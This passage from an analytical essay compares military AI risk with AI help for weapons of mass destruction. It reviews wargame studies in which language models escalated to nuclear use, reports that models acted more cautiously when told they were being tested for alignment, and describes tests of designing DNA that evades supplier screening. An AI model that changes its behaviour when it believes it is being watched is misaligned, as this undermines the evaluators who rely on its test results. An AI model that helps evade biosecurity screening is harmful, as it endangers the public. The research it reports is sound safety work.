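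Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which sometimes kill people but have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. The comparison leaves out a point Albergotti raises separately, that AI increases the number of strikes. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, more than any published toll for Minab.

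### Records that would allow a comparison

Armies do not publish figures on AI targeting comparable to the mileage and crash counts that researchers use to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. Airwars read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that the assessments did not cover the technology used to choose targets.

The military already records some of what a comparison would need. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, puts a standard label on intelligence products made with AI. The Pentagon also sends Congress a review of civilian harm. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) shows that the Pentagon sometimes acknowledges large tolls, as it did for two strikes in Yemen in 2025. If the label stayed with a target through the strike and the later review, the US military could have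 answered Airwars' question about al-Rawi.

A useful record of each strike would include:

- which AI systems and versions the staff used, and whether each one proposed the target, ranked it, summarised documents or checked the evidence;
- the date of the newest intelligence about the site, and how long a person spent reviewing it;
- an assessment of who died that draws on outside reports as well as the military's own.

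The military would also have to keep the first two items for rejected targets. Otherwise, a system that proposes many bad targets would look as good as one that proposes none, as long as reviewers caught them all. The records also need a separate entry for foundation models, including the question put to the model and its answer, because "Maven" can refer to anything from a program that draws boxes around trucks to Claude's summary of a file.

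Researchers would have enough strikes to study. Suppose civilians are harmed in 20% of strikes without an AI check and 15% of strikes with one. By a standard statistical formula, researchers would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The United States struck several times that many targets in the first weeks of the war with Iran. The two groups of strikes would also have to be similar in other ways, since officers might use AI mainly for hurried strikes, which are more dangerous whether or not AI is used.

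The military could test the new check on Maven sooner, and without firing anything, by running it on old target lists that contain known mistakes and counting how many mistakes it flags and how many valid targets it wrongly flags. The test should include many cases besides Minab, because Palantir added the check after that strike and had good reason to make sure it would catch the school.

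## Whether military use could lead to nuclear war

Targeting errors kill hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill millions. People who consider military use the gravest AI risk therefore need to explain how AI-assisted warfare could also kill millions, unless they rank risks by the harm they already do. The main explanation is escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, up to the use of nuclear weapons.

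Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, wrote that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT" (Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*). The worry is about a model that advises. For its advice to cause a nuclear war, five things would have to happen:

1. Leaders or their staff consult a model during a crisis.
2. Its advice or analysis favours escalation.
3. They accept it under time pressure, though without it they would have done something milder.
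4. The opponent responds in kind.
5. No safeguard, such as a sceptical adviser or a call between the two leaders, stops the sequence.

The first condition is nearly met. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that developers are already building applications to help senior US officials plan for crises and compare courses of action. Most of the experiments concern the advice that models give.

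### The first wargames between models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated to some degree, often suddenly. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

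Elbaum and Panter repeated part of this experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. They then told the model to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before it acted. This change took fewer than 50 words, and any staff officer could make it. It cut the model's average escalation score by 57%. Nuclear actions fell to zero, though the original version had produced only about six in ten runs.

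### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reported a more elaborate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

On each turn, the model first assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it publicly announced an intention and chose an action, which could be quite different from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced one side's chosen action with a more extreme one and told only that side.

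At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that would destroy the enemy's homeland. The models differed, as these shares of each model's appearances show:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
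| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. Both times it reached all-out war, it had chosen a less extreme action, which an accident then escalated. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every appearance and won 75% of its games. A developer who tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it much safer than it was. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

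No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

With only 21 games, the true rate of tactical nuclear use could be as low as about 76%, which would still be very high. The rules of the game are a bigger problem than the sample size. Whichever side took the more forceful action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A real leader who gives up a disputed province to avoid a nuclear war may have done well, but doing so in this game meant falling behind. The 95% rate therefore partly measures how well the models played a game that rewarded escalation.

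### What happens when the instructions change

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers in which AI players set their own aims and wrote their own moves. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, both the crisis and the nuclear exchanges escalated sharply. They ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the aims or the freedom to write moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

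Larger studies also suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a rival with no risk of retaliation. The prompt presented this as an academic game, said that the leadership expected to win, and did not mention civilians. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 76 written crises and asked them to recommend one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies as well as in Payne's:

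| Experiment | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through a crisis of up to 40 turns | 17% of appearances |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with defeat approaching | 100% of appearances |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a state that expects to win and can't suffer retaliation | 100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one response to a crisis | under 2% of answers |

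Part of the gap comes from whether the researchers counted turns or games. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of its turns would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. Counting can't explain the whole difference between 2% and 100%, so the task must matter too. These figures don't show how "escalatory" GPT-5.2 is in general.

The models Jensen and colleagues tested recommended threatening nuclear force much more often than using it. Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of their answers, depending on the model. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may be sensible, since some states do threaten early nuclear use to deter a stronger opponent.

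The models' unstable answers are the researchers' most worrying result for anyone who wants to use a model as an adviser. The researchers asked each question five times, and in 24% of the crises a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer would miss this by asking once but could discover it with little effort by asking five times, although a model can also be consistently wrong. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

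Language can affect whether a model launches. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time in English when its side was already winning, and never in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most cases regardless of language.

Models may also look more cautious in an obvious test than they would be in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Their average was 20.7. When the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower ratings.

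### Comparisons with human players

A model that escalates in half of all crises would add no danger if the officials it advised would have escalated in the same crises without it. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison between models and people. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a fictional clash between the United States and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models played the same game separately.

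GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models behaved less like the experts. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon choose targets. Describing the members of a simulated team as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team did.

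The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports on a smaller exercise, a Taiwan crisis game held in December 2023. The human team was proactive and at times aggressive, while the AI's recommendations were "consistently more reactive and defensive". This is weak evidence because it comes from one game with one human team.

Neither comparison shows whether military use of foundation models could lead to nuclear war. The game that Lamparth and colleagues used had no nuclear option, and Jensen and colleagues have not yet tested their crisis scenarios on human experts. Lamparth and colleagues cite early US military wargames in which replacing people with computer models led to more nuclear use. This hints that machines are more prone to nuclear use than people, but those early programs had little in common with language models.

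### Panda and Reddie's critique

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object to the conclusions people have drawn from Payne's study. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, and that a game without people yields data only about models and can't show how a president and a general would behave in a real crisis.

They also explain that models might escalate because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on enemies believing it. The doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

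The first objection is valid against using AI games to predict human wars. It does little to weaken the worry about using a model as an adviser, because in that case the model's behaviour is what needs studying. The second objection, if correct, strengthens the worry, because a model trained on too much text about coercion would have the same bias in a real crisis as in a game.

Some evidence fits their explanation. The most escalatory of the five models in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues was GPT-4-Base, which had learned from text but had not been further trained to follow human preferences. But it was also worse at following instructions, which could have caused some of its more extreme moves.

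League and Dawson's suspicion about game objectives is a better reason to doubt that an adviser would escalate. An official is more likely to ask for several options and their risks than to tell a model to win whatever the consequences. But in a crisis that is going badly, an official might well ask how to win before a deadline, and GPT-5.2 became most dangerous under those conditions.

### Whether leaders would accept the advice

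None of these experiments gave a model's advice to human leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis and measured whether it changed their decisions. The nearest evidence comes from simpler tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education.

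This is mildly encouraging, since cadets become officers. But the survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on the answer. The cadets could also form their own view from a picture of the target, while a president who reads a summary of intercepted messages usually can't check the originals.

Too little trust in automated systems can also be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues point out that the combat system on the *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and fired.

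In a meeting of senior officials, a respected model could discourage disagreement, since an analyst might hesitate to contradict it. One expert consulted by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared its presence to having Henry Kissinger at the table. But a president would have other advisers in the room, many with strong views of their own about nuclear war.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a model's escalatory advice to half of the expert teams but not the other half. With 48 teams, as in the Taiwan experiment, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the advice raised the share of teams that escalated from 20% to 60%. They would probably miss a smaller effect, even though a much smaller one would matter in a nuclear crisis.

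### False warnings, speed and hidden weapons

AI could also contribute to a nuclear war without advising anyone to start one. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds.

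Better software might not have made that mistake, which is a good argument for using AI in early warning. But nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so engineers have to train and test such software on simulations, missile tests and ordinary launches, and can't know how it would handle a real attack. An officer in Petrov's position would also have less reason to doubt a false alarm if the system had an excellent record of rejecting them.

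The speed of AI can lower or raise the risk of nuclear war. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and software that analyses a warning in seconds leaves leaders more of that time to think. But if one side uses AI to strike faster, the other has less time to respond. Elbaum and Panter note that leaders in a crisis often need to slow events down. A fast conventional campaign could also raise the risk, because some radars and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and an attack on one of them could look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

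The danger to hidden weapons is more gradual. Nuclear states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that some would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. If AI made it possible to track these weapons, their owner might fear, rightly or wrongly, that it would lose them, and decide to fire first. In Payne's games, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, in a scenario about the fear of a first strike, and it did so in only four turns.

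Finding a submarine relies mostly on sonar and specialised software. A language model might help combine the clues, but restricting commercial foundation models would leave most of the danger from submarine detection in place. The same is true of early-warning software. Both dangers come from military AI more broadly, and only to a small extent from the foundation models that the military-use argument is about.

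### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed on the principle when they met in November 2024. A bipartisan US bill from 2023 would have gone further by barring federal money for AI that launches nuclear weapons or selects their targets without meaningful human control, according to Stanford HAI.

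These promises cover the decision to launch but little of the analysis that leads to it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), which supports a binding ban on AI in nuclear launch, objects that one pledge to keep a human in the loop "made no mention of AI advising systems." A president could keep the promise and still personally order a launch after reading a false warning from one AI system and choosing from options written by another.

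The promises also don't cover the earlier steps in a crisis, such as boarding a ship or bombing an air base. By the time anyone considers nuclear weapons, AI may already have influenced dozens of conventional military decisions.

Other countries would struggle to check whether a state was keeping its word, because the relevant software is secret. Even if they could inspect it, they might not learn much. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that catastrophically escalate a conflict.

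A state may even see an advantage in giving up some control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, reported in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more credible if an automated system would carry it out. An enemy may doubt that a president would choose to retaliate, but an automated system would retaliate without waiting for that choice. This incentive makes the seven promises worth having, despite their gaps.

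### The weakest link

If a model recommends using nuclear weapons, the least plausible step toward nuclear war is a leader accepting the recommendation. An officer who approves targets all day may stop checking them, but the decision to use a nuclear weapon is rare and terrifying, and no leader has made it since 1945. A model's recommendation is unlikely to persuade a leader who would otherwise have refused, and no experiment described here shows that it would.

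People accept a false factual claim from a model much more easily than a recommendation. When a chatbot's error led US forces to prepare to board the Chinese ship, they only had to believe the report about the ship's cargo, without anyone agreeing to escalate against China.

The least likely step on that route comes later, between a conventional clash and the first use of a nuclear weapon. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999, but both conflicts stayed conventional. The models in Payne's games usually kept escalating, but they were playing against other models under rules that rewarded escalation. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), models played a much simpler game of attack or restraint, and 65% of games ended in war. That fell to 42.5% when the two sides could send each other messages, and real governments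 have many more ways to communicate.

Eighty years without a nuclear war are only partly reassuring. Payne points out that this is a short record, and that the crises we can study are the ones that ended without one. AI could make such crises more frequent, which would raise the overall risk even if each one remained very likely to end peacefully. The case for ranking military use above an engineered pandemic by the number of possible deaths depends on how much more frequent crises would become, which is unknown.

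## The argument that weapons of mass destruction deserve priority

Biosecurity specialists rank AI help with CBRN weapons above military use mainly because an engineered pathogen could spread from person to person and kill millions without any further decision by anyone. A targeting error could lead to that many deaths only if governments then chose to escalate.

People who give priority to weapons of mass destruction make three claims. The first is that AI models give real help to people who want to kill on a large scale but don't know how. The second is that the worst such attack, with a pathogen that spreads, would kill far more people than any conventional strike and could not be undone. The third is that an attacker would have to get past a few points that companies and governments can control, mainly access to capable models and to made-to-order DNA. The first claim matters most, because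 if it is false, an engineered pandemic is still a terrible danger but not an AI risk.

People with such aims are rare, but they exist. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed, then killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had plenty of money and some trained scientists. Its failure supports the claim that a lack of skill can be what stops an attacker, but it is also evidence of how much skill an attacker needs.

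### Why biology dominates

A chemical weapon harms only the people it reaches, so killing more people takes more of the chemical. A radiological weapon, which scatters radioactive material, would probably cause more panic and expensive contamination than deaths. A nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands, but it needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only states have built the plants that make these materials, and a chatbot's advice cannot replace such a plant. A small quantity of a contagious pathogen could be enough to kill many people because it spreads from person to person.

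Anthropic's tests reflect this difference in scale. In early 2026, Anthropic asked experts to try to plan catastrophes with Claude Mythos Preview. The chemical scenarios had to cause more than 3,000 casualties, more than the worst known terrorist attacks, and the biological scenarios had to be significantly worse than Covid-19, which has killed more than 7 million people by official counts.

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that companies concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect chemical weapons, explosives and pathogens that don't spread. Making sarin takes entirely different steps from making a virus, so a model that fails a virology test might still help with a chemical attack. They also suggest that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. *A Threshold Exceedance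 Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets a lower threshold of 100 casualties, which would cover many of the attacks Hersman and Nelson have in mind. These arguments are good reasons to test for more kinds of weapon, but they don't change which kind has the worst outcome.

### Early tests of uplift

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container of a dozen test tubes into a White House office building. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly. He said a chatbot had given him the recipe, as Hersman and Nelson recount. But Casagrande was a scientist who could tell good advice from bad, so his demonstration didn't show whether a chatbot would help someone without that expertise.

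The first controlled studies found little sign that language models help people prepare biological attacks. In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, compared attack plans by teams with and without a language model and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people that year and found at most a mild improvement over the internet alone, which could have been chance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews both studies, which are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much since.

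*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from 2025. In the study, 57 novices attempted biology problems on computers rather than in a laboratory. Those with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did even better alone, so the novices were getting less out of them than they could have.

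The critical essay *Novice Uplift?* makes the fair objection that all but one of the test sets were too benign to reveal much about weapons. But a person who becomes able to answer difficult questions about ordinary molecular biology has learned some of what an attacker would need.

### Answering questions and doing experiments

Models now beat specialists by a wide margin on written questions about laboratory work. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 was already outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The results are less impressive when a model has to decide what to do next. The table takes its scores from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*:

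| Test | Model's score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test: troubleshooting laboratory problems | Claude Mythos 5.1: 58% | Virologists: 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test: laboratory methods | Beam: 61% | Experts: 31% |
| LabBench: choosing the next experiment from a laboratory's records | GPT-6 Astra: 41% of criteria met | None; the laboratory's actual decision set the criteria |

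There were only 20 LabBench tasks, and they came from drug discovery and genomics rather than weapons research. Reilly and colleagues found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often brought out the missing knowledge, but a novice, unlike an expert, probably wouldn't know what hint to give.

A written question also makes the model's task easier, because its author has already noticed what matters. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that in a real laboratory, experiments fail for no obvious reason, images are ambiguous and observations conflict. A user who doesn't realise that the cells look sick won't mention it, and the model may then give a good answer to the wrong question. The user also has to carry out the advice by hand.

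### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without instruction, and with a harmless virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off.

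Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers estimated from all the tasks together that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

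The trial's result is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of that time, but not against a moderate one. Experts had predicted that 27% of participants with models and 12% of those without would finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also gave participants a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

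Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some skills may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions, however good the instructions are.

### Trials with trained biologists

People with biology degrees may be a greater worry than novices, because they can ask a model better questions and notice more of its mistakes. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons experience, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and the 10 who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. The best protocol in each group still had two, so none of the protocols would have worked.

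Later models have mostly made experts faster. On a scale from 0 to 4, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2 for uplift, meaning it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. None considered it comparable to a world-leading expert. The chemistry result is harder to interpret, because two experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it a zero.

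Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a similar exercise with the next model, in which teams had 16 hours to complete a research task. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, a roughly sevenfold speedup. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Working faster lets a team produce and discard more flawed plans, but the team still needs someone who can recognise a good one.

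### How developers responded

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The safeguards included filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but could no longer rule it out. According to Zhang and colleagues, one reason was a trial in which the model noticeably helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons.

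OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability and added safeguards. Its safety framework gives a model that rating if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent met this definition.

Anthropic has since replaced its safety levels with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1. In September 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, citing the model's weak original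 ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

Anthropic has become less sure of its CB-2 judgement. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it called the decision "much less clear" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its estimate of the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons also rose from "very low" in April to "low" in September.

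Anthropic changed its definition of CB-2, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Under the old definition, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" with weapons far worse than Covid-19. Anthropic conceded that many models already met that definition if it was read very literally, since they make all research more productive. The new wording is clearer, but a company that rewrites a threshold as its models approach it can't expect outsiders to simply trust the result. Mowshowitz agrees that the latest model has not reached CB-2, but wants to know what score would have changed the decision.

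Current safeguards depend on who the user is. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology filters, while organisations that want Mythos for biomedical research must apply for access. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* says that the company likewise offers its life-sciences model to eligible university laboratories.

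Filters that block attackers can also block doctors. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The filters of 2025 may have blocked too little. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

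### DNA synthesis as a control point

Biologists routinely order DNA from commercial suppliers, who can compare each order with known dangerous sequences before making it. An attacker who starts from a genetic sequence needs physical DNA, whichever AI model supplied the advice. This check can therefore work even if every chatbot's filters fail, which is why Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point.

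AI could also weaken DNA suppliers' screening. A biological design model may be able to produce a sequence that does the same harm as a known one but looks different, and screening based on similarity could miss it. Anthropic has tested whether its models can design DNA that would get past suppliers and still produce a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory, and it plans to drop the test.

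Suppose, using invented figures, that model filters stop half of all attackers and DNA screening stops 90% of the rest. Together they would stop 95%. The calculation assumes that attackers who get past the filters are no better than the others at fooling DNA suppliers. In reality they would have a model to help them, so the combined protection would probably be weaker.

Screening DNA orders has other gaps. Small machines that print DNA let a laboratory avoid suppliers, and someone who steals a pathogen from a freezer doesn't need to order anything. An insider at a research institute may place orders that look legitimate. Screening is still one of the cheaper obstacles a government could strengthen, and it hinders legitimate research much less than a broad ban on biology questions would.

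### Is the threat hypothetical?

Khlaaf and colleagues call the danger hypothetical, and nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with an AI model's help. MIT Technology Review reports, in *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

The usual reply is that it would be terrible to settle the question by waiting for a first attack. There is also a little evidence that people have tried. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases from Anthropic's September threat report in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported a biological weapon. Much research of this kind could also support a vaccine, so the cases are weak evidence of what the scientists intended. But they suggest that the people who get furthest may already be scientists, whereas most studies recruit novices.

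### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts some doubt on how sceptics interpreted the Active Site trial. They took the trial as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing a task and can't easily learn from text. The paper examines participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, focusing on a task whose first step, choosing materials and methods, could be done entirely on a computer.

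In the original trial, 56 people with models requested the right materials, but many of them requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate among people who had a chance was 41%. Measured against all 56, the rate was only 21%, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

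Those 29 may also have been the more capable participants, so better advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%. But wrong advice clearly caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Repeating the trial with these models could therefore show more uplift.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Automation could also lower the barrier. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a model wrote instructions for a robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. But few would-be terrorists own such a robot, and companies that rent out automated laboratories could check their customers.

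The need for practical skill is therefore still an obstacle, but probably a smaller one than the trial's headline result suggests. It is also a poor long-term safeguard, because nobody controls it and better models and robots are likely to reduce it.

### Is the information already public?

The laboratory and computer trials both compared models with the internet, so any uplift they found came on top of public information. Although much of a model's information about pathogens comes from published papers and textbooks, the model can do what a library can't: combine scattered papers, explain them at the user's level and suggest why an experiment failed.

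The objection is stronger when the comparison includes other AI models. If three free models already give the same advice, a fourth adds almost nothing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* compares a model with other publicly available research and tools. In its spring tests, Anthropic instead measured uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI was much weaker.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose each new model makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the one before. After ten models, the chance of success is about six times as high (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), though no single model raised it by more than 20%. A fixed baseline like Anthropic's is therefore better for tracking the total danger, while a moving one is better for deciding whether to hold back a particular model.

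### Do open-weight models make company safeguards futile?

Users can train open-weight models, whose weights are published, to stop refusing requests, and some of these models are good at biology. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded answers to one harmless question about preparing clinical samples. The best answers from the Chinese models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek scored 85%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 75% and Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question graded by one person isn't enough to rank the models, but a filter doesn't improve safety if it leads a scientist to switch to an unfiltered competitor.

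OpenAI has also published model weights. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (August 2025) reported that the company's open models beat the average human score on virology troubleshooting but did worse than PhD scientists at repairing flawed laboratory protocols.

Specialised biology models are even harder to control. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools it assessed were fully open. The developers of Evo 2, which generates genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data, but other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training. Others may be able to recreate even a closed tool. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes testing whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information.

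Safeguards on the leading closed models still have some value, because the best open models are some months behind and the safeguards delay attackers' access to the newest abilities. DNA suppliers can use the time to improve screening, and health agencies can use it to prepare vaccines. Companies that run their own models can also report suspicious users, which nobody can do for a model on a private computer. But the delay helps only if defenders use it, and it does not protect against abilities that open models already have.

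### States as attackers

States, as well as terrorists, might want these weapons. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing the treaty that banned them. States have the laboratories, materials and specialists that a lone attacker lacks, so a model may improve their abilities proportionally less. Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement to a state programme could still matter more than a large improvement in a novice's abilities. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also warns that expert users can test far more designs with AI agents.

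Most of the safeguards in this debate would do little against a state, which can train its own model or remove the refusals from an open one, and can make its own DNA. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state. The risk that a contagious pathogen could spread back to the country that released it partly deters its use, but less so if that country believes it has a vaccine.

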